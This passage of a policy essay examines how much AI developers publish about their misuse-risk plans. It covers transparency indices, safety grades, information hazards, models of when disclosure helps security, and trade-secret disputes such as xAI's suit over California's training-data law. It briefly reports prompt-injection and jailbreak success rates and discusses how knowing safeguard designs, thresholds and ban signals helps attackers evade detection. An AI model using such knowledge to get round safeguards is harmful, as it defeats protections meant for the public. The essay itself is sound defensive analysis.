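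A company that publishes a shorter document may have become less careful, but it may also have improved its internal process while simplifying the public description, or found that an old threshold made no sense. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies publish a list of changes with the reason for each. Anthropic did something similar for version 3.0, when it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally and published a long explanation, so even readers who disagreed could see what it had decided and why.

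The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. METR's count of companies with conditions for halting development dates from December 2025, so it probably overstates current commitments.

### What companies disclose about individual models

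Companies also publish test results for particular models, mostly in system cards. For example, METR cites Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and how it did on a public biology benchmark. At about the same time, OpenAI reported that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

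The public can learn from statements like these that a risk is approaching, but readers also need to know how the developer reached its conclusion. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined this more systematically, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a piece of information that a company could publish about its flagship model or its practices. Seven companies prepared reports for the index, and the researchers collected public information on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

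The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image-generation models, each scored 14. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of their models' risks but reveal too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let third parties test a model before release. Most companies do not publish the fuller records that NIST's draft guidance recommends, though they may keep them internally.

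The average had been 58 in 2024. Stanford University (2025) reported that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Some of the decline reflects a harder test, because the researchers had changed the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them stricter. But a few companies also stopped publishing facts that they had disclosed before. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated these results as the latest in October 2026.

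However, the total score is a poor measure of openness about misuse. Only ten of the 100 indicators cover a model's risks and the measures against them, and a few others cover related matters such as risk thresholds, reports of misuse and how often the company enforces its usage policy. Most of the rest cover subjects such as training data, computing power, energy use and customers. IBM could therefore score 95 even though METR lists no IBM framework for severe risks. Anthropic, which scored highest for its framework, was in the middle group here, partly because companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

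Reports of actual misuse are a separate kind of disclosure. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regularly reporting how it has disrupted malicious uses of its systems. Such reports can show the public which hypothetical threats have become real, and other developers can look for the same behaviour on their own services. They cover only the misuse that a company detected and chose to describe. If OpenAI reports more cases in one year than in the last, attackers may have become more active, or its monitoring may have improved. To tell which, a reader would need to know how much misuse the monitoring misses, which nobody can count directly.

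### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and asked seven outside experts to grade them. The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

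Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The experts failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The overall grade includes subjects such as whistleblowing and the military use of AI, so the grades for safety frameworks and risk assessment are more informative about misuse-risk plans. The risk assessment domain covers tests companies have run on their current flagship models, including trials with human participants and tests by outsiders.

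| Company | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues | Grade for safety framework | Grade for risk assessment | Group in the transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | Middle |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ | Middle |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | Middle |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- | Bottom |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | F | Not included |
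| Alibaba | No framework | D- | F | Middle |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F | Middle |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F | Bottom |

xAI and Mistral disclose little, according to all three sources, and two of the sources put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead on frameworks. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two had worked independently. DeepSeek placed in the middle of the transparency index but received failing grades from the other two sources, because most of the index has little to do with misuse.

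Some grades depend on things other than a company's own disclosures. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- for frameworks they haven't published, and the institute says this grade largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than anything the companies did on their own. Indicators in a separate domain, information sharing, include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a developer could publish an excellent misuse-risk plan and still do badly on both.

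The survey was meant to go beyond public documents. Five companies answered it, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute published the answers in full, so companies could not use the survey to share details they wanted to keep from attackers or competitors.

The grades also don't cover the most recent releases. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a new system card for them in *AI #195*.

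### Weak plans and withheld plans

Scores based on public documents can't distinguish a weak plan from one that the company has withheld. The two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, have identical safeguards, but Alder would score well for its 60 pages and Birch would score badly for its four. If a third developer, Cedar, had almost no safeguards and copied Birch's four pages, it would get the same score as Birch.

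The Future of Life Institute says that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It doesn't grade how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a company with strong practices it doesn't publish and overrate one that doesn't keep its promises.

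Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose criteria that companies ought to document publicly, so a low score is a failure of accountability even if the private plan is sound. This argument is convincing for matters such as how much risk a company will accept or who can stop a release, since an attacker gains little from knowing them. It's less convincing for security controls or the exact design of a safeguard, which a company may have good reason to keep secret.

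There is some evidence that companies withhold information for less compelling reasons than danger. In 2023 the transparency index scored companies only on what they had already published, and the average was 37 out of 100. In 2024 companies submitted reports at the index team's request, and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several explained for the first time how their usage policies work and how they enforce them. A request from a group of academics would probably not have persuaded companies to release this information if it had been too dangerous to publish. However, most of the new disclosures concerned data labour, computing power and usage policies, so they don't show that companies would be as forthcoming about the weaknesses of their safeguards.

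Outsiders can also test the models themselves. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tests showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. They also covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia, the most vulnerable model tested.

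Tests like these could at least partly distinguish Birch from Cedar, because Cedar's model would answer harmful requests that Birch's refuses. They reveal much less about safeguards outside the model, such as identity checks, investigations of suspicious accounts and plans for withdrawing a model after an attack. A developer that relies heavily on those measures might score badly on the benchmarks even if its model is difficult to misuse in practice.

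## Information that could help an attacker

*A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats security and competition as separate motives for secrecy, and only security is a matter of safety. The conflict between accountability and security, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the transparency-security trade-off, is much greater for some parts of a misuse-risk plan than for others.

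### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. Several types he described apply to misuse-risk plans. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be enough for a skilled person to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone singles out a dangerous idea from the many already public.

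A test question with its correct answer could be a data hazard if it covers a difficult laboratory step. A report that a model can complete that step could be an idea hazard, since showing that something is possible encourages others to try it. A threat profile that names the step could be an attention hazard, since it could direct attackers to it. In Bostrom's example, defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, and an adversary concludes that viruses are more promising than explosives. A developer therefore can't assume that a detail is harmless just because it is already in a textbook.

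An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable, so a single blacked-out paragraph in a chapter on biology could show a reader where to look. Bostrom also thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of the information may far outweigh the harm. To justify withholding a hazardous detail, a developer therefore also has to show that the harm from publishing it would outweigh the benefits.

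### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Cryptographers now take this to mean that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which today is usually a long random number. Spies, bribed employees and captured equipment tend to reveal a design sooner or later, and a design that thousands of people use is much slower and more expensive to replace than a key. The principle allows secrets, but they should be few and easy to change.

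For AI safeguards, the comparison with cryptography suggests publishing the design and keeping the settings secret. The comparison is imperfect because detection thresholds, unlike random cryptographic keys, are not interchangeable. If a developer flags accounts after fewer suspicious requests, it catches more attackers but also flags more legitimate users, such as chemistry students. Only a narrow range of settings is workable, so an attacker can guess roughly where the threshold lies, and the developer has little room to change it after a leak.

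AI safeguards also lack the long record of surviving public attack that gives cryptographers confidence in a cipher. They are often brittle, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute conceded. In the short term, secrecy helps a brittle safeguard more than a strong one, but the developer of a brittle safeguard has more to learn from outside criticism.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Many computer scientists believe that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers have long relied on hiding their defences. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the American law professor Peter Swire tried to explain when each side is right. He compared a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first trespasser but badly once trespassers can return, learn from each attempt and tell each other where it is. Attackers can do all of this easily over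 the internet, so hidden traps in firewalls and mass-market software don't stay hidden for long. Defenders can recover some of the advantage by moving the pits at random, which makes each attack more like a first one.

Swire made an exception for surveillance because a trespasser usually learns nothing by walking past a hidden camera, whereas falling into a pit reveals where it is.

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) reduces the problem to how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Treating each as either high or low gives four cases, and each case has a plausible example among AI safeguards.

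| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure helps attackers little | Public domain: the fact that a developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests | Open source: the general design of the safeguards on a model that the developer hosts |
| Disclosure helps attackers a lot | Military: the layout of the network that stores a model's weights | Information sharing: a new jailbreak that works on several companies' models |

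Public disclosure is most useful when many people must act on a flaw and nobody can reach them without also alerting attackers, and least useful when defenders can recognise their own side and order it to act, as an army can. A few large AI developers could warn each other about a jailbreak in private, but a developer can't privately warn everyone who has downloaded its model. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a private channel through which developers would report risks, incidents and safeguards to governments, independent experts and other developers. Developers would receive information only if they contributed some.

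### Hosted models and released weights

Most of Swire's conditions for openness hold for the safeguards on a hosted model, which people can use only through the developer's service. Anyone with an account can send the model many requests, see which ones it refuses and post successful jailbreaks online. Keeping refusal training and classifiers secret therefore delays attackers for only a limited time. Openness also has a clear benefit, because the developer can fix a flaw for every user at once.

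Other conditions hold only partly. Identity checks and bans hinder repeated attempts, so a hosted model is harder to probe than a program that attackers can run at home. Fixes for AI models may also be less complete than fixes for ordinary software. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observed in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a software patch often removes a flaw entirely. A developer who blocks one jailbreak may leave an underlying weakness that attackers can still exploit with different wording.

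Once a developer releases a model's weights, attackers can study a copy unmonitored on their own computers, so hiding the design of the built-in safeguards achieves very little. Reviewers can't do much at that point either, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Reporting a flaw may still persuade businesses to add their own protections, and it can help the developer with its next model. Outside review of the plan is most valuable before release, when the developer can still change its mind.

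### Lessons from biology and computer security

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually warn the company that makes it and publish the details later. Biologists are more cautious about research that could help someone make a pathogen, though they still argue about the right norms. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the difference largely to whether fixes are available. A company can often patch a program within weeks, but some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. Physical locks can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using a master-key system.

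In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because of fears that it would be used to mass-produce fake text. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two critics, master's students at Brown University, also drew on that field when they replicated the model and published their version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI than in computer security.

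*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from computer security. It argues that obscurity will not work for AI and that coordinated disclosure of flaws can make systems safer. The two positions are closer than they look, because Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with research that gives people a new ability, such as generating disinformation, which society cannot easily counter. A flaw in a hosted model's safeguards is more like a flaw in a website, which one company can repair. The biological knowledge inside a threat profile or a test is more like the pathogen research, even when it appears in the same document as a safeguard flaw.

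### From threat profiles to account bans

Sorting the contents of a plan by what an attacker and an honest reviewer would gain from them gives a rough order of sensitivity.

| Information | Gain for an attacker | Gain for an honest reviewer | How long the danger lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat profiles | A hint about which routes to harm worry specialists | A chance to notice missing attackers or scenarios | Potentially years in biology; often until a patch in software |
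| Test questions and results | Technical knowledge from some answers; a guide to the most capable model from results | Evidence on whether the test measures the danger | Indefinitely for some answers; until newer models appear for results |
| Safeguard design | A shorter search for weak points | A chance to find flaws and missing layers | Until a fix, if the developer hosts the model |
| Detection thresholds | Knowledge of how much suspicious activity goes unnoticed | A better estimate of how much misuse the system misses | Until the developer changes the setting |
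| Protection of model weights | Knowledge of the defences before an attempted theft | Evidence on whether the defences suit the likely thieves | Until the developer rebuilds the defences |
| Signs that lead to a ban | Knowledge of which behaviour attracts attention | A check on missed attackers and mistaken bans | As long as the developer relies on the same signs |

Threat profiles give attackers little useful information as long as they remain general. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially if other models have already demonstrated those risks. A description of an attacker's skill, budget and goal is clearly general enough to publish, but a description of the exact step at which the model helps most may not be.

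Test questions are more sensitive than test results, and NIST also draws this distinction in its draft guidance. Attackers gain little from a cyber test built on flaws that companies have already patched, but no patch can make the answer to a question about growing a pathogen harmless. Developers also have reason to keep questions private because a later model may learn the answers in training, which would make the test useless. A published score shows attackers which model is worth misusing, but those with access can find that out themselves.

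A safeguard's design and its settings call for different treatment. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers can sometimes exploit defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detection system. They also expect publication to be most helpful to people of middling ability, who can apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. A novice may not understand a technical account of a classifier, and a state's hackers might not need one, but even a novice could use an exact threshold.

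Reviewers can use such details. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators who know how the safeguards work can expose blind spots and badly set thresholds in a developer's own assessments. It also acknowledges that a leak of a classifier's weaknesses would help adversaries. Most other readers only need to know how much misuse gets past the safeguards.

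The case for secrecy is clearest for the measures that protect model weights, because a thief has to succeed only once and the developer can't undo the loss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) includes anti-theft measures among the details that could expose vulnerabilities. Redesigning a secure network also takes far longer than changing a threshold, so a description published today could still help a thief next year. The developer could instead name the kind of attacker it aims to keep out, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. That would tell a thief very little and still let the public hold the company to its claim.

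The signs that lead to a ban fit Swire's exception for surveillance, because attackers can't easily discover by probing what a developer is watching. But defenders may reveal their methods when they act on what they see. Swire gives the example of the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany secretly offered Mexico an alliance during the First World War. British codebreakers read it and wanted the United States to learn of the offer, but they made the leak appear to come from within the Mexican government so that Germany would not suspect its codes had been broken. A developer that reports on the accounts it has banned faces a milder version of this problem. Other companies can learn from a description of the misuse, but a full account of how the developer spotted it would also help future attackers avoid detection.

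Swire acknowledged that the public may want to know about surveillance for reasons other than safety, such as checking that it is lawful. Customers who wrongly lose their accounts have a similar interest, though a developer could review their cases without publishing the list of signs.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

Publishing a safeguard's design could increase or reduce misuse, depending on whether reviewers find a flaw that the developer then fixes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year to get past the safeguards on a hosted model, and 2% succeed while the design is secret (20 successes). If the developer publishes the design and nobody finds a flaw to fix, the rate rises to 3% (30 successes). If reviewers find a flaw and the developer fixes it, the rate falls to 0.5% (5 successes).

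Let *N* be the number of attempts, *p₀* the success rate before publication, *p₁* the higher rate after it, *p₂* the rate after a fix, and *q* the chance that publication leads to a fix. The expected number of successes after publication is

*N × [(1 − q) × p₁ + q × p₂]*

Publication breaks even when this equals *N × p₀*, the number under secrecy. Solving for *q* gives

*q = (p₁ − p₀) / (p₁ − p₂) = (3 − 2) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4*

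The developer should therefore publish if the chance of a fix is above 40%. Publishing would reduce the expected number of successful attacks from 20 a year to 15 if that chance is 60%, but raise it to 25 if the chance is 20%.

*N* drops out of the formula, so the number of attempts matters only if publication changes it, which could happen through an attention hazard. If publication raised the number to 1,200, the break-even chance would rise to about 53%.

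The formula also assumes that the fix arrives immediately. If it arrives after a fraction *d* of the year, and attackers enjoy the higher rate until then, the break-even chance becomes

*q = (p₁ − p₀) / [(1 − d) × (p₁ − p₂)]*

With the original 1,000 attempts, a fix that takes a week raises the figure only to about 41%, but one that takes six months raises it to 80%. If the fix takes more than about seven months, publication cannot break even within the year, though it might over a longer period.

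Evidence from ordinary software supports the concern about timing. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws whose disclosure was limited. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks and spread them across more of the potential targets, but didn't change their total volume. Earlier attacks are most harmful when defenders need a long time to respond.

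Someone might also find the flaw without publication. Suppose private reviewers have a 20% chance of finding it, and the developer would then fix it at once. The expected number of successes under secrecy falls from 20 to 17, and publication needs a 52% chance of leading to a fix to break even. A developer that already shows its design to capable outsiders therefore has a better case for keeping it from the public than one that shows it to nobody.

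Developers are unlikely to know these rates accurately. But a developer that refuses to publish on safety grounds is implicitly claiming either that attackers would gain a lot or that reviewers would probably find nothing it could fix. It could at least say which it believes.

### Claims of danger that outsiders can't check

Readers can't fully check a claim that publishing information would be dangerous without seeing the information, so a company with a weak plan can give the same reason for withholding it as a company with a dangerous secret. Cedar, the imaginary developer with almost no safeguards, could truthfully say that describing the ones it has would help attackers. NIST's limit on disclosing safeguards doesn't solve this problem, because it gives the strongest justification for withholding details of safeguards that work only while they are secret.

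*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to share stress test results that point to inadequate safeguards. Bostrom took information hazards seriously but also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have good reason to doubt insiders who insist on secrecy.

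One reply is to delay publication. Security professionals often have time to develop a patch before they announce a flaw. Swire learned from interviews with experts that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly, partly because many attackers follow a script and don't know what to do when a step fails. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues add in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that publication can't be undone, which favours waiting when the danger is uncertain. But the same reasoning could justify waiting forever, so a delay answers the objection only if the developer commits to publishing after a particular date or event, such as the repair of a flaw or the withdrawal of a model. A dangerous detail about a pathogen may never become safe to publish.

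Developers can publish aggregate results without waiting. They could report how many red-teamers they hired, how long the team worked and what share of harmful requests got through, while keeping the requests private. If such a report raised attackers' success rate in the example from 2% to only 2.1%, publication would need only about a 6% chance of leading to a fix to break even. But a fix would also be less likely than if the developer published details, because readers can't identify a particular flaw from an average. A bad average might still lead customers to demand improvements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a standard rating system could help readers compare developers, provided that the assessments have similar scopes and methods. Otherwise, a developer could get an excellent result by hiring a weak red team.

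A developer can also disclose that a safeguard exists and how well it performed in tests without disclosing its settings. For example, it might report that it bans accounts after repeated suspicious requests, and that the system caught 90 of 100 simulated attackers before they got substantial help. Real attackers would learn that the developer monitors requests, which they probably assumed, but not what triggers a ban. A good result might even deter them. Swire compared open defences to a high wall, which attackers can see and assess from far away before deciding whether to attack. A bad result could encourage them, so a developer has a legitimate reason to repair the safeguard before reporting the test. Fear of attackers is a less convincing reason to withhold the result after the repair.

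These replies still leave the developer to decide what is too dangerous to publish. Stelling and colleagues suggested that Microsoft give more detail in advance about its criteria for redacting information, which would leave the company less discretion. A company that sets its criteria before running the tests will find it harder to remove a result merely because it is embarrassing.

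## Trade secrets, competition and legal exposure

Developers also withhold information for business reasons. A competitor might copy what they publish, and a court might hold them to it. These concerns can be legitimate, but they justify withholding different parts of a misuse-risk plan than concerns about what an attacker could learn.

### Publication and confidential disclosure

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An inventor gets a patent in return for publishing an invention. A trade secret, however, ceases to exist once the public knows it, as Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. A competitor who reads about a method on a developer's website can use it freely, and the developer can't make it secret again.

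A developer can show a secret method to a regulator and keep its trade secret, provided that the regulator has a duty of confidentiality. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The case concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency risked a claim for compensation if it published data that Monsanto had submitted while a statute promised confidentiality, but not if it published data submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure. A company's protection therefore depends partly on what the government promised when the company submitted the information.

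Those promises may have exceptions. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report information about certain drugs to a state agency, which publishes most of it. The agency may not publish trade secrets unless disclosure is in the public interest, according to the court's summary of *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025). PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, argued that this exception let the state take its members' property. A district court agreed, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the decision in August 2025. The legal blog Inverse Condemnation notes that Oregon had not disclosed any trade secrets.

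PhRMA (2026) then asked the Supreme Court whether companies in "highly regulated" industries have any reasonable expectation that the law will protect their secrets. Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* listed the request as pending in September 2026. The answer could affect AI developers as governments regulate them more heavily. If the Ninth Circuit's approach stands, developers may have more reason to check when a regulator could publish what they submit.

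### BSA's objection to public reports

BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, made the most detailed business argument against the disclosures in NIST's first draft guidance. BSA (2024) objected to regular transparency reports because the draft did not address trade secrets or other sensitive information.

BSA suggested that business customers, regulators and technical experts could receive model cards or data sheets, while plain-language explanations might serve the wider public better. Companies could use contracts and industry templates to give customers unpublished details. Regulators might need sensitive information for an investigation, but they would have to keep it confidential. Because the public has no such duty, BSA concluded that companies must publish less than they share privately.

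It named several kinds of information that it wanted to keep out of public reports:

- **Test methods and results.** BSA said that publishing them could raise concerns, and that results might be irrelevant if the developer had since fixed the problem.
- **Details of training data.** Companies could give a general overview, but BSA argued that more detail would expose valuable investments and could help attackers undo a model's protections.
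- **Underlying documentation.** BSA wanted NIST to say that developers need not share the records behind each recommended practice with the public or with third parties.

BSA was right that audiences differ, and the UK government had made a similar distinction. BSA's argument about test results is weaker, because a developer could publish the original result and explain how it fixed the problem, which would tell readers more than publishing nothing. BSA also combined commercial and security reasons without saying which applied to which detail. A result that would embarrass a company in front of customers may be useless to an attacker, and competitors may already know a detail that would help an attacker.

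BSA's alternative for sharing information between companies would leave out much of a misuse-risk plan. Under its template, model developers would give businesses that build on their models an overview of the training data, known limitations and prohibited uses. The template has no entry for threat profiles, safeguards or the results of misuse tests. A bank that relied on it might learn that the developer prohibits hacking but not how well the safeguards prevent it.

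BSA's members included OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, which would have had to write the reports, and many companies that buy or build on other developers' models. This may help explain why BSA supported sharing information between businesses but resisted public reports. Its position was also more restrictive than OpenAI's own promise to publish evaluation results for major releases.

NIST's second draft partly accommodated BSA in its advice on internal records and sensitive details, but it still recommended that public reports include test methods and results.

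### What a competitor could use

To qualify as a trade secret, information must be valuable because others don't know it. Hattingh explains that companies can more easily claim "nuts and bolts" details, such as manufacturing instructions, than general descriptions. A competitor can copy detailed instructions, but it gains much less from learning only that they exist.

The table applies this test to the parts of a misuse-risk plan. The ratings are judgments about competitive value, not predictions of how a court would rule.

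| Part of the plan | What a competitor could gain | Competitive value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds and stop conditions | A hint about when the company might delay a release | Low |
| General threat profiles | Some saved research | Low |
| Results for a released model | Material for comparing products | Low; competitors can often run their own tests |
| Results for an unreleased model | Early knowledge of its abilities | High until release |
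| Test questions and methods for getting the best performance from a model | Expensive work that the competitor could skip | Medium to high |
| Classifier design and training data | A way to block misuse with fewer false alarms | High |
| Staffing and running costs | An estimate of the company's spending and priorities | Medium |

A safety classifier can be commercially valuable. Customers dislike models that refuse harmless requests, so a developer whose classifier blocks dangerous requests but not chemistry homework has a better product. The developer may have spent a lot of money on examples for training the classifier to tell the two apart. It can disclose that it uses a classifier, and report how much misuse the classifier stops, without publishing those examples.

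A capability threshold is much harder to defend as a trade secret. Suppose a company says it will stop a release if a model can help novices make a biological weapon and the safeguards aren't strong enough. A competitor can't use that sentence to build a better model. It might guess that a launch will be late, but only if it also knows that the model has reached the threshold. Most companies with a safety framework already publish their capability thresholds.

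Companies may also want to keep a threshold private because outsiders could notice when they break it. Trade-secret law is a poor justification for secrecy meant to avoid accountability.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013 shows how a broad claim of trade secrecy can fare in court. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is and whether the developer cleaned it. The law applies to models released since the start of 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

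xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. In its complaint, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning them. Competitors that learned its sources could acquire the same data, xAI argued, and those that learned the sizes could find gaps in their own collections. To show that it kept these facts secret, the company cited confidentiality agreements, limits on which employees could see the data and for how long, and exercises that simulate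 security breaches.

xAI made two arguments under the Takings Clause. It said that forced publication directly appropriated its property, because the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret. It also argued that, even if this was not a direct appropriation, the regulation interfered with its property so much that California owed compensation. Courts usually assess that second kind of claim by weighing the economic damage, the purpose of the government's action and whether the owner reasonably expected to keep the information secret. Hattingh knew of no successful claim of direct appropriation involving a trade secret, and thought the other argument more orthodox.

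On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. He found that xAI had standing to sue but had not shown it was likely to succeed on any of its claims.

On xAI's takings claim, the judge accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets. But *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he criticised xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading". xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but it had not alleged that its own data were unique, its datasets unusually large or small, or its cleaning methods distinctive (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

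xAI argued that California was violating the First Amendment by forcing it to publish the summaries. The judge found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than political speech. He applied an intermediate test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest without going further than necessary. The evidence on whether California had gone too far was still thin. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim, but an injunction required xAI to show that it was likely to win.

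xAI argued that the law was vague because it did not define terms such as "dataset". The judge considered the record too undeveloped to rule in xAI's favour, and noted that xAI had used "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

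xAI has not lost the whole case. It could still offer specific evidence about its datasets, and it would not necessarily have to publish them to do so. In its motion it pointed out that courts have issued protective orders to keep AI training data confidential during litigation. A developer that says a plan contains trade secrets could likewise identify them to a court or a regulator in private.

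Other developers' disclosures make xAI's claim harder to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries under the law, and Mondaq reports that neither named a specific dataset. Hattingh argues that it would be highly unusual for information this general to be a trade secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that xAI's claim would be much weaker if California accepted those summaries as sufficient.

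### Why training data differs from a misuse-risk plan

Training data directly affect how good a model is, so a competitor that knows a developer's sources may be able to improve its own product. Most of a misuse-risk plan describes limits on what people can do with a model, which is less useful to a competitor. xAI told the court that it had made a high-level disclosure without revealing its trade secrets, and cited its published safety framework.

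Hattingh expects laws about catastrophic risk to withstand takings claims better than AB 2013, because the public has a more urgent interest in preventing major loss of life and damage in the billions of dollars. These laws also allow companies to withhold trade secrets. Sokhansanj calls California's permission to redact them a "safety valve", but redaction could also defeat part of the purpose of disclosure.

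AB 2013 applies to models that companies released before the law existed, which helps xAI argue that it had expected secrecy. Developers have less reason to expect secrecy for their safety policies, because they have known since at least 2023 that governments want these published, and many promised in Seoul to publish them. A company that wrote its threshold after making that promise would struggle to argue that disclosure was unexpected.

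Information about safeguards can overlap with trade secrets. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this without information about the data. CAIDP is an advocacy group that supports AB 2013, and its view of the best safeguard is open to dispute. But a developer that relies on this method has to explain it in its plan. It could say that it removed material on making pathogens more dangerous and report how the model then performed, while keeping the filter and the rest of its data secret.

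### Published promises and legal liability

A company can also get into legal trouble by publishing a promise and then breaking it. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated the breach of a published privacy policy as possible deception. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that tells customers it reviews every serious misuse alert within a day but often takes a week. California's SB 53 bans some false or misleading statements by large developers about how they manage catastrophic risk.

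A developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. "We review every serious alert within 24 hours" is easy to disprove with the company's own records, while "we may review alerts as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. A cautious lawyer will prefer the vague version even if the company does meet the 24-hour standard. Readers then don't learn about a good practice because the company fears the consequences of an occasional lapse.

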